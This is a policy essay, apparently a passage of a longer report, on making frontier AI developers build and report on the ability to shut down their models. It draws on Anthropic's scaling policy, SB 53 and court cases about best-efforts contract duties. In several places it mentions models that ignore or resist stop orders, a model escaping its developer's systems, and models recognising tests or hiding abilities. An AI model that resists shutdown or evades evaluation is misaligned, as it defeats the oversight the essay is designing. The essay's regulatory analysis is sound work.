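Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out the theory in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They divide a company's work into planning, acting and producing an output, and a regulator can intervene at any stage. It can require particular equipment, such as a chimney filter, or limit the output, such as the amount of smoke. Under management-based regulation, it intervenes in the planning by requiring the company to identify its own risks, choose its own controls, and keep records of whether they work.

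Coglianese and Lazer recommend regulating firms' planning when the firms differ too much for one equipment rule to suit them all and inspectors can't measure the harm cheaply enough to enforce a limit on output. Food safety is one of their main examples, because factories differ and inspectors can't test every item for bacteria. American meat and seafood processors therefore have to work out where contamination could occur and monitor those points.

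Frontier developers resemble one another more than food factories do, but their technology changes so fast that a required method could soon be out of date. No one can reliably measure whether a model would obey an order to stop in an emergency, either. In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Colton Crum apply the theory to AI, arguing that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed barriers. They propose that regulators instead use something like a dog's leash, which allows movement but works only while someone holds the other end.

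The best evidence that planning rules can work comes from pollution regulation. Massachusetts requires factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how they could use less, but does not require them to carry out the plans. Lori Bennear compared factories in states with and without such laws in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007). Factories that had to plan cut their toxic releases more than those that did not, although the effect disappeared after about six years. The factories reported their own releases, so some of the improvement may not have been real.

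A factory that uses less of a chemical also spends less on it, so planning can reveal savings that the company wants anyway. A shutdown system saves a developer no money in a normal year, so planning rules may be less effective for shutdown than they were for pollution, unless the law also requires the developer to act on its plan.

### Contracts for things nobody can specify

Businesses face a similar problem when they commission something no one has made before. Ronald Gilson, Charles Sabel and Robert Scott studied such deals in *Contracting for Innovation* (2009). In one, the drug company Warner-Lambert and the biotechnology firm Ligand agreed to look for new drugs together without knowing what they would find.

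A contract like this can't describe the product, so it sets out how the parties will work together. They agree to exchange information regularly, review progress jointly, and refer disagreements to more senior managers. Either side can usually leave at set points. As they work, each learns how capable and honest the other is, and each becomes harder to replace. Gilson and his colleagues argue that courts should enforce the commitment to collaborate without deciding what the product should have been.

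The US government buys much of its research on comparable terms. Under the standard Limitation of Cost clause in its purchasing rules, the contractor promises its "best efforts" to do the work within an estimated cost. It must give written notice, with a revised estimate, when it expects total spending to pass 75% of the original estimate within the next 60 days. Unless the government agrees to a higher figure, it need not pay more than the original estimate and the contractor need not continue.

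Some of these contracts describe the research only in general terms but specify how much effort the contractor must put in over a stated period. To collect its fee, the contractor has to certify that it made that effort, and a false claim for payment can cost it three times the government's loss. The contractor can still recover its costs if the experiment fails, but it may have to bear the excess if it overspends without giving notice.

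A best-efforts duty can be quite precise if it comes with a budget, notice deadlines and records. Government contracts are an imperfect model for AI regulation, because the government is the contractor's customer and can stop paying. A frontier developer earns its money elsewhere, so its regulator needs another way to penalize late reports, such as barring the developer from training its next model until it files the report.

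### Trust but verify

California's SB 53 applies some of this thinking to AI. The fullest defence of the approach from the law's supporters is *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer and 12 co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The paper starts from the "evidence dilemma" that California's legislators also faced, between acting too early and waiting too long. It proposes letting companies design their own risk management, requiring them to disclose the evidence behind it, and giving public bodies the power to check it.

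The paper treats SB 53 as a law to be improved as better evidence becomes available. It argues that California still needs more organisations able to evaluate models, better reporting of serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. It adds that the state has to decide how detailed safety frameworks should be and which incident reports deserve attention first. Most of these gaps are in the "verify" half, where ARI also found SB 53 weak.

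Singer and colleagues disclose that, since their work on the Carnegie report, one co-author has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California emergency office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. Both companies have an interest in a law that lets them choose their own safeguards, though the report also calls for the state to check them more closely.

### Certification in return for legal protection

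That adviser, Dean Ball, had earlier proposed that private bodies do most of the checking. Under his plan, set out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government commission would license several competing organisations to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) when someone else misused their models and caused harm.

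Ball prefers this to lawsuits because judges and juries with no particular expertise would otherwise write the first AI safety standards, case by case. Private bodies could hire specialists and revise their standards quickly. Developers would lose the protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and a private body could withdraw it from any developer that broke its standards.

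Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission revoke a careless certifier's licence, which would end the protection for all its clients at once. Developers would then have a reason to avoid certifiers known to be lax. But the commission might hesitate to use a power that also punishes developers who did nothing wrong. Ball half concedes this when he calls the power a "blunt instrument".

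When a safeguard is unproven, no developer can qualify for a certificate that requires it to work. If the certificate requires only reasonable attempts, an injured person loses the right to sue even though nobody knows whether the safeguard works. Ball suggests a softer version that would suit this case better, in which full protection might stop at, say, $500 million of property damage. Above that, a court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, but the victim could try to prove otherwise.

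His plan gives developers less incentive to prepare to shut a model down than to prevent misuse. A developer would remain liable if a model escaped from its own systems and harmed other people, so the protection would give it no extra reason to prepare for an escape. A certifier could still require shutdown drills for certification, and a developer that wanted protection from misuse claims would then have to run them.

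### How Anthropic replaced its pause commitment

The fullest trial of this approach is a voluntary one by Anthropic. In February 2026, the company replaced a promise about safeguards with promises to publish information.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined the nearer levels of safeguards in detail and left the higher ones mostly undefined. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced the third level of safeguards, mainly to stop people with modest skills from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. The company's promise to pause also had an exception. According to Williams and Freund, a footnote in later versions of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capability without equivalent safeguards.

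Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It argued that if careful companies paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. It had also found its own thresholds ambiguous, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Finally, one company might be unable to provide the higher safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a RAND study that found the strictest security standard for model weights is "currently not possible" and that meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*.

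Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stronger safeguards for future models are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

| Subject | What Anthropic promised in version 3.0 | What an outsider can check |
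|---|---|---|
| Existing protections against chemical and biological weapons | To keep them or adopt others at least as robust | Partly, by attacking the model |
| Stronger safeguards for future models | To recommend them to the industry, and pursue some as goals | Whether it publishes the goals |
| Safety roadmap | To publish goals and report progress; the goals are not "hard commitments" | Whether it meets the dates |
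| Risk reports | To publish one every three to six months | Publication, but only some of the evidence |
| Delay | To delay if it is clearly ahead, or if all its closest rivals have strong safeguards and it does not | Very little, because Anthropic judges when this applies |
| Governance | To keep a responsible officer and a channel for staff complaints, and hire a yearly outside reviewer | Whether it followed procedure, not whether its decisions were sound |

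The risk reports are the most important addition. They cover released models and the riskier of the models that Anthropic uses only internally, and must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the responsible officer approve each report. If a report relies heavily on the argument that rivals create similar risks anyway, it also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

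Anthropic can change any of these promises if its board approves and it consults the Trust. But a false risk report could have legal consequences, because SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It may therefore be easier for the state to act against a false report than it would have been to enforce the old promise to pause.

### The case for the firm promise

Many critics valued the old policy because it was supposed to hold even when keeping it became expensive. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that people relied on the promise when making important decisions, and calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Since Anthropic can change the plan at any time, outsiders mostly have to trust the company. He also points out that the industry recommendations are Anthropic's own account of what safety requires, so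 by that account a company that does less is not doing enough.

Karnofsky accepts part of the complaint. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression. But he thinks some of the old requirements were distorting its safety work.

Williams and Freund also argue that if Anthropic had kept the old promise and used its exception, it would have had a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports.

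The critics are right that a promise to publish is weaker than a promise to stop. But the promise to stop never constrained Anthropic much, since the company was able to drop it as soon as it decided the promise no longer made sense. A voluntary pledge of either kind is therefore a poor substitute for law. Anthropic partly agrees, and says in its policy that outside bodies should ideally decide whether each developer's case for safety is good enough.

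### Revisions since February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, with mixed effects on outside scrutiny. In April it clarified that it might still pause in cases the policy didn't cover, and later that month it gave the Trust power to demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. The May version mainly redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

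Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) requires the company to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports. But it no longer entitles all staff with regular clearance to read the complete report. Anthropic must show it to at least 200 people and can give other employees a redacted version. Employees are the people most likely to notice a false statement, so letting fewer of them read the full report weakens a check that takes the company almost no effort, though Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to share widely.

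Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated AI research. A model does not cross it if AI progress stays steady overall, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. An outside review is required only when a report covers a model above this threshold and omits important information from the public version. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The power to order a review when none is required matters more if a company both defines the threshold and decides whether its models cross it. At Anthropic, the Trust now has that power.

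The roadmap has a more concrete record. In February Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027 for building an internal system that could find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its "bug bounty" programme, who earn rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October, after comparing the system with bounties it had run between April and September.

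Anthropic (2026) also postponed its goal for the first phase of its "moonshot" security research from 15 May to 30 September, explaining that it had given the resources to other security work. After completing its data retention goal, it decided not to set a new one. Outsiders can see these changes because the company had published dates, but they can't easily tell whether the reasons were good.

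Anthropic has also slowed down, though no promise required it to. Besides delaying training its next model, it has paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This gives some support to those who thought the old pledge unnecessary, although Anthropic can end a voluntary pause at any time.

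### What an inspector can check

Even if nobody can test the safeguard, a developer produces a lot of evidence while working on it. A law could require the developer to report six things.

| What the developer reports | How an inspector could check it | How a developer could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Money and staff | Accounts, payroll and interviews | Relabel ordinary engineering as safety work |
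| Computing power | Records of jobs run in its data centres | Run large experiments that teach it little |
| Tests fixed in advance | Compare every result with the original test plan | Choose easy tests |
| Dated milestones | Compare the delivered work with the stated goal | Set goals it has almost reached |
| Failures | System logs and confidential reports from staff | Avoid looking for them |
| Decisions to proceed | Signed records and board minutes | Write the reasons after deciding |

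Spending is the easiest to measure but is the weakest evidence of safety. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to a minimum number of staff or amount of investment for its roadmap goals, much as a research contractor agrees to a stated level of effort. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic said in November that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. An inspector could confirm both numbers, but the number of fixes shows little about how secure the company is without an estimate of how many problems remain.

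Results mean more if the developer has to choose its tests in advance. Suppose a shutdown method doesn't work but has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck. If the developer tries 20 independent tests and reports only the successes, its chance of having at least one to report is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If a developer runs 20 tests of an ineffective safeguard and must register them all beforehand and report every result, the regulator will usually see at most one lucky pass. But registration can't make a test reliable if the model can detect that it is being tested.

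A developer should also report its doubts about its own evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes, or have stronger hidden abilities. A regulator could ask the company what it is doing about each possibility. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

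Records of decisions to proceed are useful mainly after an accident. If a developer's engineers had warned that a model might ignore a shutdown order, the record would show who read the warning and why they continued. A manager who has to sign the record may also take the warning more seriously. The law could require the developer to send the regulator a dated copy before proceeding, to prevent the developer from rewriting the record later.

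Outsiders need enough access to check what companies report. Amodei has proposed "embedded evaluators", independent experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. The White House Accord also calls for outside evaluators. Whether evaluators find what companies would rather hide depends on how independent they are and what they are allowed to see.

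### The shutdown duty as a duty to report

In this form, the clause could read:

*(1) A frontier developer shall publish a plan for becoming able to stop every copy of its model within ten minutes of an order to do so. The plan shall state the money, staff and computing power that the developer will devote to this work over the next year, the tests it will run, and its milestones with their dates.*

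*(2) Every three months, the developer shall report to the regulator what it spent, the result of every test, and every milestone it missed. If a model fails to stop when ordered, the developer shall report this within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was harmed.*

*(3) Before it trains or uses a more capable model, the developer shall send the regulator a record, signed by its chief executive, of the evidence that it can stop the model and its reasons for going ahead.*

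*(4) The developer shall give an independent verifier, approved by the regulator, access to the systems, records and staff needed to check these reports.*

*(5) A developer shall not begin training a more capable model while a report is overdue. A failed test that the developer has reported is not a breach of this section.*

Subsection (2) would cover a model that openly ignores a stop order for an hour without hurting anyone. A developer probably doesn't have to report such an incident under the current state laws. A developer that took 40 minutes to halt its own systems in a drill would have to report the figure but would not be in breach. If its rivals reported times under a minute, the regulator would learn that faster halts are achievable and could press the developer to explain the difference.

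The clause would deter missing reports better than false ones. A missing report is obvious, so the chance of a penalty is close to 100%. If each day's delay counted as a separate violation with a $1 million fine, the fines would cancel a developer's $50 million gain from an early release in 50 days, even without the bar on training. A false report is harder to detect. If the chance of a penalty is still 20%, the fine would have to exceed $250 million, as before. The verifier's access and the protection for whistleblowers are meant to raise that chance.

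Protecting honestly reported failures should make developers more willing to test. The regulator could still use the results, though, and a company might still fear that an injured person would use them in court. A legislature could keep the reports confidential, as SB 53 does with summaries of internal risk assessments, but customers and researchers would then learn less from them.

A developer could comply with every subsection, report that it had no idea how to stop its next model, and train it anyway. Supporters would answer that officials would at least know this before an accident and could ask for stronger powers. Getting those powers may take too long if the model is already running. The legislature could shorten the wait by letting the regulator turn a reported result into a binding standard once several developers had achieved it. For example, the regulator could set a maximum time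 for developers to halt models on their own systems. But developers might have no such result for models that resist being stopped, and the regulator would then have only a record of what each company had tried.

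## Can a regulator or court show that efforts fell short?

A record of what a company tried gives a regulator little leverage unless someone can show that the company should have tried harder. People who think best-efforts duties are weak doubt that anyone can show this while a safeguard is unproven, but those who want developers to justify or report their work expect that a court or an inspector often could.

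Courts have decided very few cases about frontier AI, but many about companies that promised to work towards an uncertain result, such as a new drug. Most of these are contract disputes brought by a business that lost money rather than by a regulator. The judge still has to decide how much effort the company owed and whether it made that effort.

### The basic rule, from a beer case

In 1972 the Falstaff Brewing Corporation bought the Ballantine beer brands for $4 million plus a royalty of 50 cents on every barrel it sold over the next six years. Falstaff promised its "best efforts to promote and maintain a high volume of sales". By its own count, it lost $22 million on the brands. In 1975 a new controlling shareholder, Paul Kalmanovitz, cut Ballantine's advertising from $1 million a year to $115,000 and closed four of Falstaff's six retail distribution centres. Falstaff returned to profit,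 but by 1976 Ballantine's sales had fallen about 46% from their 1974 level, while sales for all brewers outside the largest 15 had fallen 13%.

In *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corporation* (1979), a federal appeals court held that Falstaff had broken its promise to use best efforts to sell Ballantine beer. Judge Friendly wrote that the promise did not require Falstaff to spend itself into bankruptcy. But Falstaff could not put profit first without fairly considering the effect on Ballantine's sales volume, even though it was free to run its own brands that way.

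The court also made the case easier to prove. The sellers' representative did not have to identify the steps that Falstaff should have taken, only to show that Falstaff didn't care about Ballantine's sales volume. The burden of proof then shifted to Falstaff, which had to show that it could have done nothing significant without financial disaster. British safety law puts the burden on the company from the start, by statute.

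To set the damages, the trial judge assumed that without the breach, Ballantine's sales would have fallen only as fast as those of two similar cheap beers, Rheingold and Schaefer. Friendly accepted that this might overcompensate the sellers, since Falstaff did not have to do everything its rivals did. But he thought a company in breach should bear that uncertainty.

A developer that broke up its shutdown team to save money, and never asked how this affected its ability to stop a model, would closely resemble Falstaff. The comparison is weaker for a developer that is trying and failing to build an unproven safeguard, because Falstaff's duty was to sell beer, which everyone in the case knew how to do.

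### Johnson & Johnson's surgical robot

Medical products are a closer match, since nobody knows in advance whether a new one will work. When a large company buys a start-up with an unfinished product, it often pays part of the price only if the product reaches agreed milestones. The sellers no longer control the work, so they ask the buyer to promise to make an effort to reach them.

Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought the robotics company Auris in 2019 for $3.4 billion, plus up to $2.35 billion for meeting ten milestones. Five of them depended on iPlatform, a six-armed surgical robot still in development. J&J was already developing a rival robot, Verb, and Auris worried that this would hurt iPlatform.

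The contract in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* required J&J to match its own usual practice for "priority medical device products of similar commercial potential at a similar stage". According to LeGrow (2026), both sides understood that J&J had only one such product, an orthopaedic robot called Velys. J&J had given the Velys teams aggressive deadlines and cash incentives for quick regulatory clearance. The contract let J&J consider ten factors, including expected profit, but not the cost of the milestone payments.

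The trial judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, found that J&J had instead made iPlatform compete against Verb soon after the purchase and then combined the two projects. J&J later "effectively shelved" iPlatform and paid none of the $2.35 billion, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* (2026). According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Delaware Supreme Court Applies Plain Language of Merger Agreement* (2026), J&J had also written the expected payments down to zero in its accounts, and the judge found that it had acted intentionally to avoid them.

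She awarded the sellers more than $1 billion. About $300 million of that was for the first iPlatform milestone, according to *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud* by Weinstein, Richter and colleagues. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court struck out that part and upheld almost everything else. The final judgment was about $811 million, according to the sellers' law firm, Selendy Gay (2026). Part of the judgment was for fraud, because J&J's chief executive had presented a $100 million milestone as almost certain ten days after J&J's deal team learned of a patient's death that put the milestone in doubt.

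J&J won on the first milestone because the contract tied payment to one regulatory route, 510(k), which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The regulator closed that route for iPlatform's first use. The trial judge held that J&J then had an implied duty to try a slower route, but the Supreme Court disagreed because the parties could have foreseen the problem and the contract put that risk on the sellers. The duty still applied to the later iPlatform milestones.

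A shutdown duty could lapse in the same way if it named a single method. Suppose a law required a developer to use best efforts to have an off switch installed in every AI chip, and the chip makers refused to include it. The developer could argue that it owed nothing more, even if it could have pursued other ways of stopping its models.

### Alexion's antibody

The drug company Alexion bought Syntimmune in 2018 to get an antibody for rare autoimmune diseases. It paid $400 million upfront and promised up to $800 million more for reaching eight milestones. Under the contract, Alexion had to make the efforts "typically used by biopharmaceutical companies similar in size and scope", though it did not have to act against prudent business judgment.

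In *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, Zurn (2024) found that none of Alexion's competitors had worked under the same conditions. The judge therefore asked what a hypothetical typical company would have done, and used four competitors with drugs of the same class as a rough guide.

In April 2020 Alexion cut most of the antibody's funding to protect a promise to investors that it would launch ten products by 2023, a reason given in an internal email. The judge held that a typical company would not have made such a cut to protect one firm's publicity target, particularly as all four competitors had kept their projects moving that year. But the sellers recovered nothing for this breach because they could not prove that the funding cut had made the project miss a milestone. The pandemic and a contaminated drug supply had also delayed the project.

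The sellers had more success challenging Alexion's conduct after AstraZeneca bought the company in July 2021. AstraZeneca had promised its investors $500 million in recurring savings. That autumn, Alexion's staff drew up a decision tree under which development would continue if patients' immune reactions to the drug did not affect its safety or efficacy. The data showed no such effect, and an outside consultant saw no safety concern, but Alexion ended the programme in December. The judge found that Alexion's stated reasons did not match its own documents, and that the pursuit of savings had influenced or driven the decision.

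Less than two months before the trial was due to begin, Alexion reissued one of those documents, a study report, with "no impact" changed to "no reduction". The new wording no longer matched a test in the contract. The judge gave the reissued report no weight.

Zurn reached this conclusion without deciding whether regulators would have approved the drug. Each side offered forecasts, but the judge relied on none of them. This matters for unproven safeguards because a court can find that a company gave up on a project too soon without first deciding whether it would have succeeded.

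The damages did depend on the chance of success. In a second opinion in the same case, Zurn (2025) multiplied each remaining milestone payment by its probability and discounted the result for time. The seven payments totaled $670 million, and the award was $180.9 million, or 27%. Alexion also owed $130 million for a milestone it had reached but refused to pay for.

The sellers had supplied some faulty drug material, for which Alexion may set off about $12 million. The judge resolved that dispute with help from a court-appointed expert, according to *Shareholder Representative Services, LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, a letter from the Delaware Court of Chancery to the lawyers. A court could also appoint an expert if two sets of AI experts contradicted each other. When Zurn (2026) wrote to the parties in August, they were still settling the terms of the final judgment, so there was no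 appeal ruling yet.

A regulator would have an advantage over these sellers. If a statute sets a fine for the breach itself, the regulator does not have to prove that more effort would have produced the safeguard, or what the safeguard would have been worth.

### Cephalon's abandoned treatment

A company can also win in court after abandoning a project. Cephalon bought Ception in 2010 for $250 million, plus up to $400 million if American and European regulators approved its antibody for two uses, treating a type of asthma and an inflammation of the oesophagus. The asthma treatment won approval and the sellers received $200 million. Cephalon gave up on the oesophagus treatment in 2011, shortly before Teva, a larger drug company, bought Cephalon. The sellers later sued for the other $200 million.

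The sellers' contract was weaker than the other two. It gave Cephalon "complete discretion" over development, provided it made the efforts of "a company with substantially the same resources and expertise", with "due regard" to the cost. The sellers compared Cephalon and Teva with six of the world's largest drug companies, including a partnership that had developed a successful treatment for the same disease. But those companies had revenues of $14 billion to $48 billion, compared with Cephalon's $2.2 billion.

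In *Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc*, Glasscock (2024) asked whether a reasonable company with the same costs and risks would have gone ahead in its own interest. Earlier in the case, he had suggested that a comparison with real companies might be the right test, but after the trial he called it "unworkable" because no other company had faced the same conditions.

Cephalon's records provided good evidence on that question. The antibody had already failed to improve patients' symptoms more than a placebo did. Cephalon brought in two former Ception employees, put three proposals to the American regulator and spent more than $7.5 million. The regulator rejected all three proposals and recorded its reasons in its minutes. In 2017 outside consultants advised Teva that a new trial was unlikely to succeed.

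The sellers did find one awkward email, in which a Teva manager had written that the $200 million milestone payment might be the "killer" for the project. J&J's contract would have forbidden that reasoning, but Cephalon's allowed it, since the payment was one of the costs that a reasonable company would consider. The sellers also pointed to six years in which Teva had done almost nothing about the treatment, but they had to prove that this was unreasonable, and they failed. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision for the trial judge's reasons in a short order, *Jeff Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc* (2025).

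### AstraZeneca's vaccine

The European Commission sued AstraZeneca in Brussels in April 2021, with much less time than the Delaware sellers had. Before regulators approved its Covid-19 vaccine, the company had agreed to use its "best reasonable efforts" to make and deliver 300 million doses. The contract defined these as the efforts a company of similar size and resources would make, given the urgent need to end the pandemic. AstraZeneca delivered only about 30 million doses in the first quarter of 2021 and expected to reach about 100 million by the end of June, when all 300 million were due.

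AstraZeneca argued that it had promised only to try, and that the yield of a new manufacturing process was unpredictable. The contract treated British factories as available for EU supply, but AstraZeneca had kept the output of one of them for Britain. The Commission concentrated on this point, which was easier to prove.

In a provisional ruling on 18 June, the judge found a serious breach. He ordered AstraZeneca to deliver 50 million more doses in three batches by 27 September or pay €10 for each missing dose, up to €500 million. The Commission had asked for 120 million doses by the end of June and a penalty of €10 per dose for every day of delay.

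Both sides claimed victory. AstraZeneca had kept delivering during the case and expected to supply everything the court had ordered by the end of June, so the ruling probably changed little about its production. In September 2021 the two sides settled, and AstraZeneca committed to deliver the remaining 200 million doses by the following March, with rebates for late deliveries. By then the company understood its production better, and a firm schedule replaced most of the argument about effort.

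| Dispute | Standard for the company's effort | Evidence that mattered most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falstaff | Best efforts, short of ruin | Sales compared with other brewers; a policy of putting profit first | Sellers won; upheld on appeal |
| J&J | Its own practice for priority devices | Treatment of Velys compared with iPlatform | About $811 million, including damages for fraud, after a partly successful appeal |
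| Alexion | A typical company of similar size | Its own decision tree and trial data | $180.9 million for lack of effort, and $130 million for a milestone it had reached |
| Cephalon | A reasonable company in its position | Regulator's minutes and an outside review | Buyer won; upheld on appeal |
| AstraZeneca | A company of similar size, given the pandemic | A factory that it did not use for the EU | 50 million doses, or €10 per missing dose; later settled |

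### Regulators and "reasonable" security

*LabMD v. FTC*, a 2018 ruling on data security, shows what can go wrong when a regulator enforces a broad duty. An employee of LabMD, a medical laboratory, had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file of about 9,300 patients' personal details. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's main consumer protection agency, ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such data.

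The appeals court was willing to assume that LabMD had broken the law, but it threw out the order. It imagined the FTC asking a judge to punish LabMD for leaving a particular measure out of its security programme. The FTC's expert would testify that reasonable security required the measure, LabMD's expert would disagree, and the order would not mention the measure. A judge can punish someone for disobeying an order only on clear and convincing proof, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case. The judge could not find that the FTC had met that standard without, in effect, writing a new rule after the event.

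The ruling was about the wording of an order, which has to be more precise than a statute. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), another appeals court let the FTC sue the hotel group Wyndham over weak security under a general ban on "unfair" practices. Hackers had broken into Wyndham's systems three times, and the judges thought that after the second attack, at the latest, the company should have known its security might be unlawful.

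In 2019 the FTC began writing more specific data security orders. Andrew Smith, then head of its consumer protection bureau, described the changes in a January 2020 blog post that mentioned the LabMD ruling. The orders still required a general security programme, but they added measures such as encryption, access controls, staff training and prompt software updates. An outside assessor, whom the FTC could reject, had to examine the programme, identify the evidence for each conclusion and keep the documents for the FTC. A senior executive also had to certify the company's compliance each year.

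These additions make a breach much easier to prove. An inspector can check whether a company encrypted a database without having to decide what counts as reasonable security. A false certificate is also a separate problem for the company.

Vague orders had some use before this. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the FTC's claims that it had broken a 2012 order, including the order's requirement for a reasonable privacy programme. But most of those claims were that Facebook had misled its users, which the FTC could prove without defining a reasonable programme. Because Facebook settled, no court tested the order's wording.

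An order about shutdown could follow the FTC's newer orders by requiring a timed drill every three months, naming the staff who must be able to trigger a halt, and having an outside assessor observe the drill. The FTC was able to list its measures because security engineers already agreed on them. Engineers have no such list for an AI model that resists being stopped, so that part of the order would again require something "reasonable".

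### What separated the wins from the losses

The sellers of Auris had the best comparator because a court could measure J&J's efforts against its own work on another project, Velys. J&J could not object that another firm had more money or better luck, and it had the records of both projects. Comparisons with other firms were less effective. They helped against Alexion only as a guide to what a hypothetical company would do, and they failed against Cephalon.

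Other firms would be an even worse benchmark for AI developers. The few frontier developers differ widely in money and computing power, much of their safety work is secret, and possibly none of them can stop a model that resists. A judge could imagine a typical frontier developer, as the judge did for Alexion, but would have far less industry practice to draw on.

A legislature could copy J&J's contract and compare the developer with itself:

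*A frontier developer shall work towards being able to stop every copy of its model within ten minutes of an order to do so, and shall give this work the same priority for staff, computing power and deadlines as the launch of its main products.*

Suppose a developer pays bonuses to a product team for meeting its launch date, while its shutdown researchers wait four months for computing time. A court could find a breach based on these facts without knowing whether any shutdown design would have worked.

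The developer would probably object that the two projects are not alike, because J&J's contract compared products with similar commercial potential and a shutdown system has almost none. The legislature would have to settle that objection by declaring the comparison valid in the statute. A young research field can also use only so many engineers, so equal priority could not sensibly mean equal spending. And a developer that was slow and careless about its products would have a weaker duty than an energetic one, unless the law also set a minimum.

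Courts decided most of these cases on the records, sometimes in the company's favour. The Alexion trial produced more than 3,400 exhibits, and the most damaging were ordinary working documents. Cephalon's records documented a series of serious attempts and why they failed. A developer that tested several shutdown designs, took outside advice and then stopped would probably win on similar evidence, even though it still couldn't shut down its model. Under a best-efforts duty, it is easier to show a breach by a company that has quit than by one that is trying and failing.

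The sellers could demand these documents because they had filed a lawsuit. A regulator needs either the power to inspect or a case strong enough to take to court, such as California's suit against OpenAI. Companies also learn from such cases, so a developer that expects a dispute may have its lawyers review what its engineers write down.

The contracts that worked also specified the resources in some way. J&J had to give the device the same treatment as its priority devices, and AstraZeneca's contract identified where it could make the vaccine. Cephalon's contract let it weigh every cost against the likely profit, so the sellers were protected only against decisions that made no business sense. A shutdown duty would offer similarly little protection if it let a developer stop whenever the work was not commercially worthwhile, because the work almost never would be.

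These cases show that a court can find that efforts fell short, but the share of plaintiffs who won doesn't estimate how often a regulator would succeed, because the disputes are not a random sample of promises to make an effort. The economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that people tend to settle when the outcome is obvious, so the cases that reach judgment are disproportionately close ones. The Delaware sellers also had hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, which made long trials worth paying for.

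A successful claim can also take years. Auris's sellers signed their contract in February 2019 and got their final judgment in January 2026. Money could still compensate them, but after a similar delay in a case about a shutdown duty, the court would be judging a model that the developer had long since replaced. The Brussels judge was able to rule in less than two months because the dispute was largely about a factory that already existed.

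## Do firm requirements bring a missing technology into being?

A legislature that doesn't want courts to judge effort can set a result and a deadline, and leave the engineering to the companies. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, define this as technology forcing if no existing technology can meet the standard. Supporters of holding developers to results expect such a rule to produce the missing safeguard, because companies will find the money and the engineers once they have no alternative. Critics expect the companies to miss the deadline and the legislature to give way.

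Lawmakers have tried to make industry develop new technology for car exhausts, trains, power plants and encrypted messages. Carmakers and railroads delivered it, but at least five years late. The US government is repealing the power-plant rule before any plant has had to comply, and the British regulator does not appear to have used its power over messaging services.

### Car exhausts

In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons in exhaust by at least 90% from 1970 levels by the 1975 model year. Nitrogen oxides had to fall by a similar share a year later. No car on sale came close to meeting these limits. Engineers knew that a catalytic converter, which passes exhaust over metals such as platinum, could turn much of the pollution into less harmful gases. But lead in petrol ruined the catalyst, and nobody had shown that a converter would last the 50,000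 miles the law required. Companies could not legally sell new cars that missed the standard, and they could be fined up to $10,000 for each one they sold.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could postpone the standards by one year only if a company established that effective technology was not available and EPA found that the company had made all good-faith efforts to comply. The delay also had to be in the public interest, and EPA had to consider a study by the National Academy of Sciences. So the law imposed a duty of result but made effort a condition of any delay. According to the historian Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*, EPA held hearings and technical assessments between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether to use this "safety valve".

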